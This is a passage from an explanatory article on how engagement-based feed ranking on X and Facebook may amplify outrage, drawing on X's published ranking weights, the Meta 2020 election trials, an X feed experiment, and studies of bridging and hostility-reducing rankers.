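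Another spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Wall Street Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The parties had made a narrower complaint, that the change had made their own posts more negative. That could be true even if the change had no effect on how divided Poland or Spain was.

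### What a reply was worth on X

Twitter published parts of its ranking code in 2023, including the weights. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, Messing considered the release authentic but "highly redacted" and incomplete. A predicted reply was worth 27 likes, close to the 30 that Facebook had given a substantial comment five years earlier. A separate prediction, that the post's author would respond to the reply, had a weight of 75, according to a list reproduced in *Twitter thoughts for you* (2026).

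Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today reported in 2026 that X had not done so. The code that X released in January 2026 described a new system but left out the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026). Commentators used the old weights instead. *Twitter thoughts for you* quotes a widely shared guide from that month that still listed 13.5 for a reply. The real weights did not become public again until August.

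| Published version | Like | Reply | Reply to a mutual follow's original post | Likes per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | No separate weight listed | 27 |
| January 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 10, or 40 for mutual follows |
| Early December 2026 | 0.708 | 5, if unchanged | 20 | About 7, or 28 for mutual follows |

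Nobody outside the company can tell when the reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5, so outsiders can't match the fall to any change in what people saw. The fall may also matter less than it seems. According to a comment in the August code, described in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), the weights reflect how often people take each action as well as how much X values it. The 2023 system and Phoenix may predict different reply rates for the same post. If Phoenix's predictions were 2.7 times as high, a weight of 5 would have the same effect as the old 13.5.

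### The change for mutual follows

On 14 July, Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X's algorithm had a new boost for people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, had called it a "small tweak". In a post reproduced in *Twitter thoughts for you*, Bier wrote that X had noticed its algorithm lacked data on mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt like a "battleground" with strangers. Bier also hoped the change would help groups form around shared interests. The announcement didn't mention ragebait.

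Bell (2026) reported Bier's departure on 5 August in *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining*. Bier stayed on as an adviser, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Head of Product at X steps down*. On 18 August, after Epstein and colleagues published their study of values on X, Bier replied that its findings were no longer true. In the post, which 404 Media quoted, he called the reply predictor the "largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait and said X had known that angry replies led to more of it. He said X had since given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

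Bier's statement about the cause is valuable because he had been in charge of the product, with access to its internal data, and he described the same loop that Epstein and colleagues had inferred from a small number of replies, in which arguing with posts brought people more of them. He was also admitting, against the company's interest, that X knew anger was driving its feed. His claim that the problem is largely solved makes X look better, and he gave no figures, no definition of ragebait and no account of how X had measured it. X did not formally respond to the study, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, whose writer thought the claimed reduction didn't match their own feed.

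The size of the boost is also uncertain. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach* both read the August code as adding 15 to the base weight of 5, which gives 20, or four times the base. A fifteenfold boost would give 75. Bier may have misremembered an addition as a multiplication, or X may have used a larger boost in July and reduced it before publishing the code. In the August worked example, the friend's photo overtakes the political post once its reply weight reaches about 17.7, so a weight of 20 is barely enough, while 75 would put the photo far ahead.

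The boost applies whether the expected reply is friendly or angry. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that it favours posts from friends that the model expects the user to reply to, which could include a friend's infuriating post about politics. If the political post in the example came from a mutual follow, its score would rise from 0.117 to 0.567, more than four times the photo's. The change can reduce ragebait overall only if most ragebait comes from people the user doesn't know. That fits Bier's description of a battleground with strangers, but X hasn't published data on it.

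### Could it have cut ragebait tenfold?

A few users' reports give a rough idea of how much the feed changed. Twitter claimed in 2023 that about half of the posts in the ranked feed came from accounts the user followed. In February 2026, Jonathan Stray measured the share in his own feed at 16%, and two other people measured 5% and 11% in theirs. *Twitter thoughts for you* found 27% in one user's feed in April and 37% after the July change.

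Even if all of this last user's ragebait came from strangers, the drop in strangers' share of the feed from 73% to 63% would have reduced it by only about a seventh, assuming their posts were as infuriating as before. A reduction of nine tenths would require the remaining strangers' posts to have become much calmer. Another user quoted in the same piece said that 90% of their feed suddenly came from people they followed. If that user had also started at 27%, the number of strangers' posts in their feed would have fallen by 86%, which is close to nine tenths. The boost may therefore have had a very large effect on people with many active mutual follows and little on those with few. These reports come from a handful of self-selected users, some of whom wrote within days of the change.

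X's crackdown on engagement bait in its payment programme, which Hutchinson reported on 16 July, came at about the same time. If people who made ragebait for money lost income and posted less, ragebait would have declined even without a change in the ranker. Creators also had little time to respond to the boost, because Bier made his statement only about five weeks later. A boost for mutual follows gives them a reason to follow many strangers in the hope of being followed back, and X would need a longer record to show whether the improvement lasts if many do this.

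Facebook's 2018 system also treated interactions between friends differently from those between strangers, and political parties still found that attacks worked best, which is a reason for caution about X's rule. But the parties may have reached people through pages and reshares instead of friendships. X's rule covers only original posts by mutual follows, so it could work better. The US midterm elections in November 2026 gave parties a reason to try to get around the rule, and comparing their posts and reach before and after July would help show whether they succeeded.

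### Changes from August to December 2026

X kept adjusting the ranker during the autumn. The details come from Mick, who reads each release of the code with help from the AI model Claude. These details describe the published code, and Mick notes where it doesn't show whether a feature is running.

The penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose by 29% between August and early December, but the weight of a like rose by 42%, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. Measured in replies, it rose from 8.6 to 11.1 if the base reply weight is still 5. The comparison with replies matters more for ragebait, which gets most of its score from them. But X sets its weights partly according to how often people take each action, so it may have raised the penalty only because people were pressing "not interested" less often. The penalties for muting, blocking and reporting stayed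 the same.

On 19 November, X added labels for posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off. Its Grok spam check assigns the labels. Since the early December release, the system has looked up the labels of the top 200 candidate posts when building a feed. According to X's description in the code, the ranker ignores predicted replies to posts labelled as pushing for replies. The public code doesn't include the last switch needed for this, so Mick couldn't confirm that it is on, but thought it likely because the lookups would otherwise be pointless.

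The label could greatly lower a post's rank. With December's weights, the infuriating post in the example would drop from about 0.108 to −0.042 without its reply term, and X's ranker places posts with negative scores below all the others. But Grok might not label such a post. "Reply if you agree" is easy to recognise as a request for replies, but a politician who insults the other party may get thousands of replies without asking for any. If Grok labels only explicit requests, creators could avoid the label by leaving out the request and still draw replies with insults.

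X has also built a score reduction that its code calls "negativity", but has left it switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. Despite the name, neither condition is based on what the post says or how people feel about it. A flood warning might well get many reposts and few likes. An outrageous post that people argued with but didn't share could avoid the reduction, which may be one reason to test such a rule before turning it on.

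### What an experiment could settle

X could test Bier's claim by switching off the boost for a random group of users. People who didn't know which version of the feed each post came from could then judge how much of each version was ragebait. Both groups would have the same news and payment rules, so any difference between them would come from the boost. X already has some of the tools for experiments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a feature that assigns each post-viewer pair to one of 100 groups so that X can consistently withhold a chosen percentage of posts, though the default is zero.

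Outsiders can't test how much ragebait a new weight would remove from real feeds, because they would need X's predictions for real users and a record of which posts X showed them. They can check how a new weight would change a score. Antipov reports that the August release included synthetic data and smaller configurations that let people run the system without X's servers.

Even a well-run experiment on users would miss much of how creators respond. If X stopped rewarding replies in the feeds of 1% of its users, a creator with a typical audience would lose some reach among one follower in a hundred, probably without noticing, and would keep posting the same things. The feeds in the experiment would still draw on the same supply of angry posts. The experiment would not measure any improvement from creators changing their posts, or the effect of any new tricks they found.

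To measure how creators respond, a platform would have to change the reward for most of an audience at once, for example in one language, and compare the results with similar languages that kept the old rules. The Polish party's account suggests that creators' responses could matter a great deal, because its team changed what it wrote after Facebook changed the feed for its whole audience. But there is no comparison country, so we can't tell how negative the party's posts would have become without Facebook's change.

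## Does the loop change what people believe and feel?

A feed can fill up with attacks on the other party without changing how anyone votes or whom they dislike. To test whether feeds change people, researchers have randomly assigned users to ranked or chronological feeds and surveyed them about politics. In the best-known trial, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, they detected no change in attitudes. In a later trial on X, researchers found a change among people who switched to the ranked feed but not among those who left it.

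### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In August 2020 Meta put survey invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of those who accepted saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking.

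The volunteers were heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. Those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the control group. Some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, as Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, recounts. What people saw on Facebook also changed a lot:

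| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | +15.2% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% | −43% |

The drop in uncivil posts on Facebook fits the Twitter audit, which found more anger in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. But Facebook's ranker had also been limiting posts from untrustworthy sources, so people saw more of those posts when it was turned off. On Instagram, incivility didn't fall.

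None of this detectably changed people's attitudes. Political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other) all stayed about the same. The economist Cunningham (2023) compared the Meta trials and puts the estimated effects on affective polarization below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.03.

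Two related trials on Facebook had similar results. One removed all reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. People's political attitudes didn't change significantly, but they knew less about the news, because reshares had also been bringing them reliable reporting. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes the other trial, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of its 23,377 participants. Those participants saw less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

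Andrew Guess offered some reasons for these results in an interview, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023). The trials changed three months of an experience that for some users had lasted more than a decade. Political news made up only about 6% of what people saw on Facebook, and they also got information from television, friends and colleagues.

### Meta's emergency measures

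Meta was changing its ranker while the trial ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, which the original paper didn't report. The control group therefore didn't see Facebook's normal feed.

The public knows what only twelve of these measures did. A leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write, described them (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*). One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so 60% confidence meant a 60% reduction. Meta dropped this rule in early December and brought it back after the attack on the Capitol. Another rule, which demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, ended on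 30 November.

Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency measures caused this whole drop, affected only the ranked feed and lasted throughout the trial, Facebook's usual ranker would have shown about 3.4% untrustworthy content instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would still be higher, but by 28% instead of 69%. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. The measures may also have had an effect larger than this drop if false stories about the election were surging at the time.

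Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and they told critics that their findings were more nuanced than Meta had suggested. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

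The criticism weakens the findings about misinformation more than those about attitudes. According to Cunningham, the attitude surveys took place about six weeks into the trial on average, within days of the election, so many answers came before the later measures could have had much effect. But Cunningham also notes that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content by then. The trial therefore can't rule out that a ranker without those reductions would affect people more.

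### X in the summer of 2023

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help because the platform already let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person normally used. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

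The design amounts to two experiments. The researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranker on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and of turning it off among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more engagement or more conservative views. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

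| Outcome | Ranker turned on | Ranker turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All of these political views combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

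Turning the ranker on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. These are substantial shifts for seven weeks. But people didn't become more hostile toward the other party or change which party they identified with.

The ranker probably pushed views in a conservative direction because of the posts it showed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure anger, so the trial can't establish whether outrage helped shift people's views.

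The same kind of ranker might push people the other way elsewhere. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the ranker promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative content in that setting. The researchers suggest that the effect depends partly on the preferences of a platform's owner. The effect also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

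### Accounts that stay followed

The trial can rule out that X's ranker made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative only while they used it, since turning it off should then have removed about that much. The P value for the combined measure implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the change after turning it off, so at most about a quarter of the effect could have disappeared within seven weeks.

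Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and they start following some of them. After the trial, people who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. Switching also changed what their chronological feeds would contain. These would include 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

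People who were already using the ranked feed had presumably started following such accounts before the trial. After switching to the chronological feed, they still followed those accounts and saw their posts. The same could be true of Facebook, where the share of posts from like-minded sources fell only from 53.7% to 48.1% when people moved to a chronological feed. In a letter to Science about the Meta studies, Messing likewise notes that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarize the network a user builds.

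But nobody in the X trial switched the ranker on and then off. The explanation combines results from two sets of people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it could still come from traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

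A follow-up study could test the explanation by moving users of the chronological feed to the ranked feed for seven weeks, moving them all back, and asking a random half to unfollow the accounts they had added. If only the people who kept those accounts still held more conservative views a few months later, the accounts would be the likely cause. If both halves did, the views must have lasted without the accounts.

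When people leave a platform in a trial, they also lose contact with the accounts they follow there. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which a break from Facebook reduced political polarization. Cunningham is sceptical of that result. About half of the effect came from a question about whether people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and without that question the effect was no longer statistically significant. The trial's two measures of affective polarization also showed no significant change. A six-week break from Facebook before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, but the result missed the researchers' preset threshold for significance. These trials offer only weak support for the idea that followed accounts keep people's attitudes from changing.

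### One pass through the loop

Like the possible test of X's boost for mutual follows, the ranking trials change the feed for too few people to affect what creators post. Other users and the ranking model also carry on as before. The friends of someone in Meta's chronological group still used ranked feeds, as Iyer notes, so ranking still influenced what they posted and shared. The trials therefore miss what Milli and colleagues call "general equilibrium" effects, which appear once everybody has adjusted to the change.

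An invented example shows how much a trial could miss. Suppose 10% of the posts on a platform would express outrage if it had never ranked by engagement. After years of such ranking, creators have learned to make it 20%, and the ranker shows outrage one and a half times as often as it occurs in the supply. Outrage then makes up 30% of the ranked feed and 20% of a chronological feed, so a trial comparing them would find a difference of ten points. If the platform ended engagement ranking for everyone and creators slowly went back to their old habits, outrage would fall from 30% to 10%, a drop of 20 points. If the ranker showed outrage only as often as it occurred in the supply, the trial would find no difference, even though ranking had doubled the share of posts expressing outrage.

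The error can also go the other way. A chronological feed rewards frequent posting, so if a platform switched everyone to one, creators might flood it with hasty posts. A trial with a few thousand viewers would never reveal this effect. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* concluded that chronological feeds may not improve social media, and the long-run result could be worse than the Meta trial suggests.

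Cunningham guessed that the total effect of social media was 10 or 20 times larger than the effect measured in such trials, after allowing for longer exposure, effects on friends and family, and several other differences. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so the Meta results are compatible with social media having caused a large part of the increase.

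Other evidence makes it unlikely that social media is the main cause of rising polarization in the United States, as Cunningham argues. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries adopted the same platforms without becoming more polarized, and Americans also get a lot of partisan news from cable television and talk radio. This evidence doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from social media.

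### Does ranking change the supply?

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, agrees that it matters whether ranked feeds change people's beliefs, but argues that they also change what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and this gradually changes the supply of messages for everyone. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" and argues that it can do serious harm even if trials find mixed short-term effects on people's views.

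The loop plausibly changes what creators post. Twitter users expressed slightly more outrage after others rewarded it, and European parties told Facebook that its ranking change had made their posts more negative. But no study has compared all the posts on a platform with what people would have posted without engagement ranking.

The claim that a larger supply of uncivil posts harms people is harder to defend. In Meta's trial, a chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43%, but people's feelings about the other party didn't measurably change. If ranking had increased the supply by a similar proportion, there is no obvious reason to expect a larger effect on readers. The harm would have to build up over years or reach society in some other way. For example, a party that wins attention with attacks might become less willing to compromise in parliament, even if its followers' feelings haven't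 changed.

Evidence on false beliefs doesn't support the argument much either. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large panel surveys, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, with records of what people did online. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram wasn't associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Someone who agrees with Clementson could reply that false stories also reach people who don't use these platforms, through friends and television, so comparing heavier with lighter users would miss the harm. That may be right, but the same objection could be raised against any null result from individual users.

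Clementson's argument implies that creators would write calmer posts if a platform stopped rewarding outrage for the entire audience they depend on. It would count against the argument if they kept posting the same things for a year or more, or if creators who don't depend on ranked feeds, such as talk radio hosts, changed just as much over the same period.

### Designs that could measure the whole loop

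To test this prediction, a platform could randomize whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts, such as neighbourhood networks. It could leave the old ranker in place in 100 communities, give a new one that doesn't favour outrage to half of the members in another 100, and give the new one to everybody in a final 100. Continuing the invented example, the results might look like this if creators adapt:

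| Who gets the new ranker | Outrage in the supply | Seen with the old ranker | Seen with the new ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 30% | – |
| Half of the members | 15% | 22.5% | 15% |
| Everybody | 10% | – | 10% |

In the mixed communities, the amount of outrage seen by people with the old ranker and people with the new one differs by 7.5 points. An ordinary trial would measure only this difference. People with the old ranker also see 7.5 points less outrage in the mixed communities than in the communities where nothing changed. Their ranker is the same in both, so this second difference must come from the supply. If creators didn't adapt, the supply would stay at 20% everywhere and the second difference would be zero.

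The platform would have to train a separate model for each of the three sets of communities, because a shared model would keep training on people's reactions to the old feed and use them to rank the new one.

A trial like this needs far more people, because members of the same community tend to resemble each other. The standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number surveyed in each community and ρ is the share of the variation in attitudes that lies between communities. With 1,000 people surveyed in each of 200 communities and ρ at 0.01, the 200,000 answers would be equivalent to about 18,000 independent ones. This would be enough to measure an effect on attitudes to within about 0.03 standard deviations, the same precision as Meta's trials. If ρ were 0.05, the answers would be equivalent to fewer than 4,000 independent ones.

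A platform could also randomize creators. For a random half of political accounts, the ranker could ignore predicted replies to their posts in every viewer's feed for a year, and researchers could compare what the two halves wrote. This would measure how creators respond much more directly than a trial on viewers. But the accounts compete for the same places in the feed, so some of the reach that one half lost would go to the other, which could exaggerate the difference between them. The accounts whose predicted replies were ignored might also keep copying angry rivals, which would shrink the difference. Few platforms would want to tell political candidates that their reach had been cut at random.

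Another problem with long trials is that platforms change. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate the 2020 trials because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much. Instagram, for instance, moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining experiments at a relevant scale with models of the underlying mechanisms. For example, if a trial measured how quickly creators respond to a change in reward, a model could use that figure to predict the effect of a ranker built after the trial.

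Researchers would also need to know when the ranker changed. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms, partly because a company that knew researchers were studying it could temporarily improve its feed. The company would have many more opportunities to do this in a year-long trial than it had in three months.

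## What weakens the loop?

Measuring the whole loop could take years, but platforms can act on parts of it now. They can collect better signals, rank by a different objective, or let users choose the objective. Lawmakers can force them to make some of these changes.

### Asking users what they think

Propensity weighting and exploration make predictions of behaviour more accurate, but the feed still ranks by behaviour. Surveys collect users' own judgments instead. The platform picks users at random and asks them about a post they have just seen, for example whether it was worth their time, so the answers don't come mainly from the small group of very active users who produce most likes and comments. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that five of the seven platforms at a workshop they held were already using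 surveys like this.

Platforms can't ask everyone about every post, so they train models to predict the missing answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for short videos on Facebook. Each day, Meta asks users in a random share of viewing sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It converts the answers to yes or no and weights them to correct for differences in who gets asked and who replies. It then trains a small model to predict the answer from the main ranker's engagement predictions. Videos with a high predicted answer get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low one move down.

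The new model classified 71.5% of videos correctly, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb it replaced. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But violations of Facebook's rules fell by only 0.34%, and there is no particular reason to expect less outrage, because people who enjoy political fights can truthfully say that videos of them match their interests.

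A predicted answer can also become a new proxy. Suppose 80% of people who finish a video say it matched their interests, compared with 40% of those who stop early. If half of the viewers finish, a model that has learned this pattern predicts that 60% of all viewers will say the video matched their interests. The creator then adds "wait for the last second" to the opening, and 90% of viewers finish. The prediction rises to 76%, although the video matches viewers' interests no better than before.

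New surveys would correct this error. Viewers would still give the video the same answers, so retraining on them would weaken the link between finishing and satisfaction. But Meta also uses the survey model's predictions, instead of real answers, as labels to train part of the system that retrieves candidates. An error in the survey model could therefore affect which videos are ranked at all.

These predictions are often weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If predictions and answers are both normally distributed, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean prediction, but their actual answers average only about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean answer.

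The wording of the survey question also matters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others, and "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that most answers are 4 or 5. Companies can also experiment until they find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Even so, in a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political content partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%.

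### Costs that reverse over time

Platforms also score posts for quality, using paid raters, software or simple rules. A post's quality score is the same for every viewer, unlike a predicted reply or survey answer. A post may score lower if it is spam, clickbait or a copy of someone else's work.

Using such scores can reduce engagement in a short test but increase it in a longer one. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranker for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube found a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos that its software classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but recovered by three months and then rose above that of a comparison group.

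According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a change based on experiments that run for one or two weeks. A company that relied on such experiments would have rejected YouTube's change, so some of the apparent conflict between engagement and quality may come from tests that are too short. Still, not every remedy will necessarily regain the engagement it loses at first. Both examples concern clickbait and similar material, which people may tire of faster than political anger.

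### Rewarding approval from both sides

Even with better signals, a platform must decide what to reward. Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by groups that usually disagree. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper about the fact-checking system on X, contrasts this with engagement ranking, which rewards strong reactions, whether positive or negative.

The simplest version is max-min agreement, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) defines as ranking items by the lowest approval rate they get from any group. The table applies it to four invented posts on a platform where 70% of users are on the left and 30% on the right. The last column is for a second method.

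| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval overall | Max-min score | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report of a right-wing scandal | 85% | 25% | 67% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Insult aimed at the right | 90% | 10% | 66% | 10% | 0 |
| Plan to repair local roads | 65% | 60% | 63.5% | 60% | 0.125 |
| Insult aimed at the left | 10% | 90% | 34% | 10% | 0 |

Ranking by overall approval would put the insult aimed at the right above the road plan, because the left has more members. Ranking by max-min agreement puts the road plan first and both insults last.

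This rule needs to know who belongs to which group. X's Community Notes learns people's positions from their past ratings instead. Users write notes to correct or explain posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is a constant for the whole system, iᵤ reflects how generous a rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note. The note's intercept, iₙ, captures how helpful people find it regardless of their viewpoint, and X uses this number to decide whether to publish the note.

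This example applies the formula to the table, with μ at 0.5, equally generous raters, the left at −1 and the right at 1. The insult aimed at the right has a position of −0.4 and an intercept of 0, which gives it a rating of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. Its popularity on the left counts towards its position instead of its intercept, so more left-wing raters wouldn't raise its intercept. The road plan has an intercept of 0.125, the highest of the four.

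The table also shows a drawback of bridging, which ranks the accurate report of the scandal well below the road plan because the right dislikes it. *Community Notes* describes a similar criticism, that bridging favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false. Bridging also can't help when nobody writes a note about a false post, because there is nothing to rate.

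Some evidence supports bridging, which means ranking posts higher when they appeal to people across political divides. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 study inside Facebook, which found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. In an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, a bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer to agreement in some cases. What the researchers called an intelligence algorithm, tested in the same experiment, made people's factual judgements more accurate than engagement ranking did.

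Bridging can also give people a false picture of what others post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made people overestimate the prevalence of moral and emotional posts favouring their own side, and this overestimate was linked to a greater intention to write such posts. A bridging ranker showed fewer of these posts, but people then underestimated how common some of them were. A calm feed could therefore hide anger that politicians and neighbours ought to know about.

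### Moving hostile posts on X

The best-known field trial of a different objective moved hostile posts down rather than moving bridging posts up. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's ranked feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight.

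The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while two control groups kept their usual feeds. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives these results:

| Outcome compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
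|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the trial (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Unlike the comparisons with a chronological feed, this trial changed how people felt about the other party. One likely reason is that it changed their feeds more. Hostile posts had made up 10.6% of participants' feeds, so moving nearly all of them down removed almost ten percentage points. Meta's chronological feed had cut uncivil posts on Facebook by only 1.4 points. The two trials used different definitions, but participants on X clearly started with much more hostility in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues had excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political.

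Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates the two-point improvement with about three years of change in the American population. That comparison makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence allows, because the researchers measured it a day after a week-long change to participants' feeds. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then. The estimate for warmth is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. However, more hostility moved feelings in the opposite direction, so the two halves of the trial support each other. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

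It isn't clear how much engagement a platform would lose by doing this. The early version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published study found that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The early version also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than non-political ones. A ranker could therefore fill a feed with hostile posts just by favouring political ones.

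### Five rankers for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking. They chose three of the rankers through a competition and added two simpler ones themselves.

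| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
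| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on the user's interests from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |
| **All five combined** | | **−0.027** |

The combined effect was a reduction of about 1.5 points out of 100 in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, statistically significant at the 5% level. Part of the reduction came from people liking opponents more, and the rest came from feeling cooler toward their own side. Generalized social trust rose by 1.7 points.

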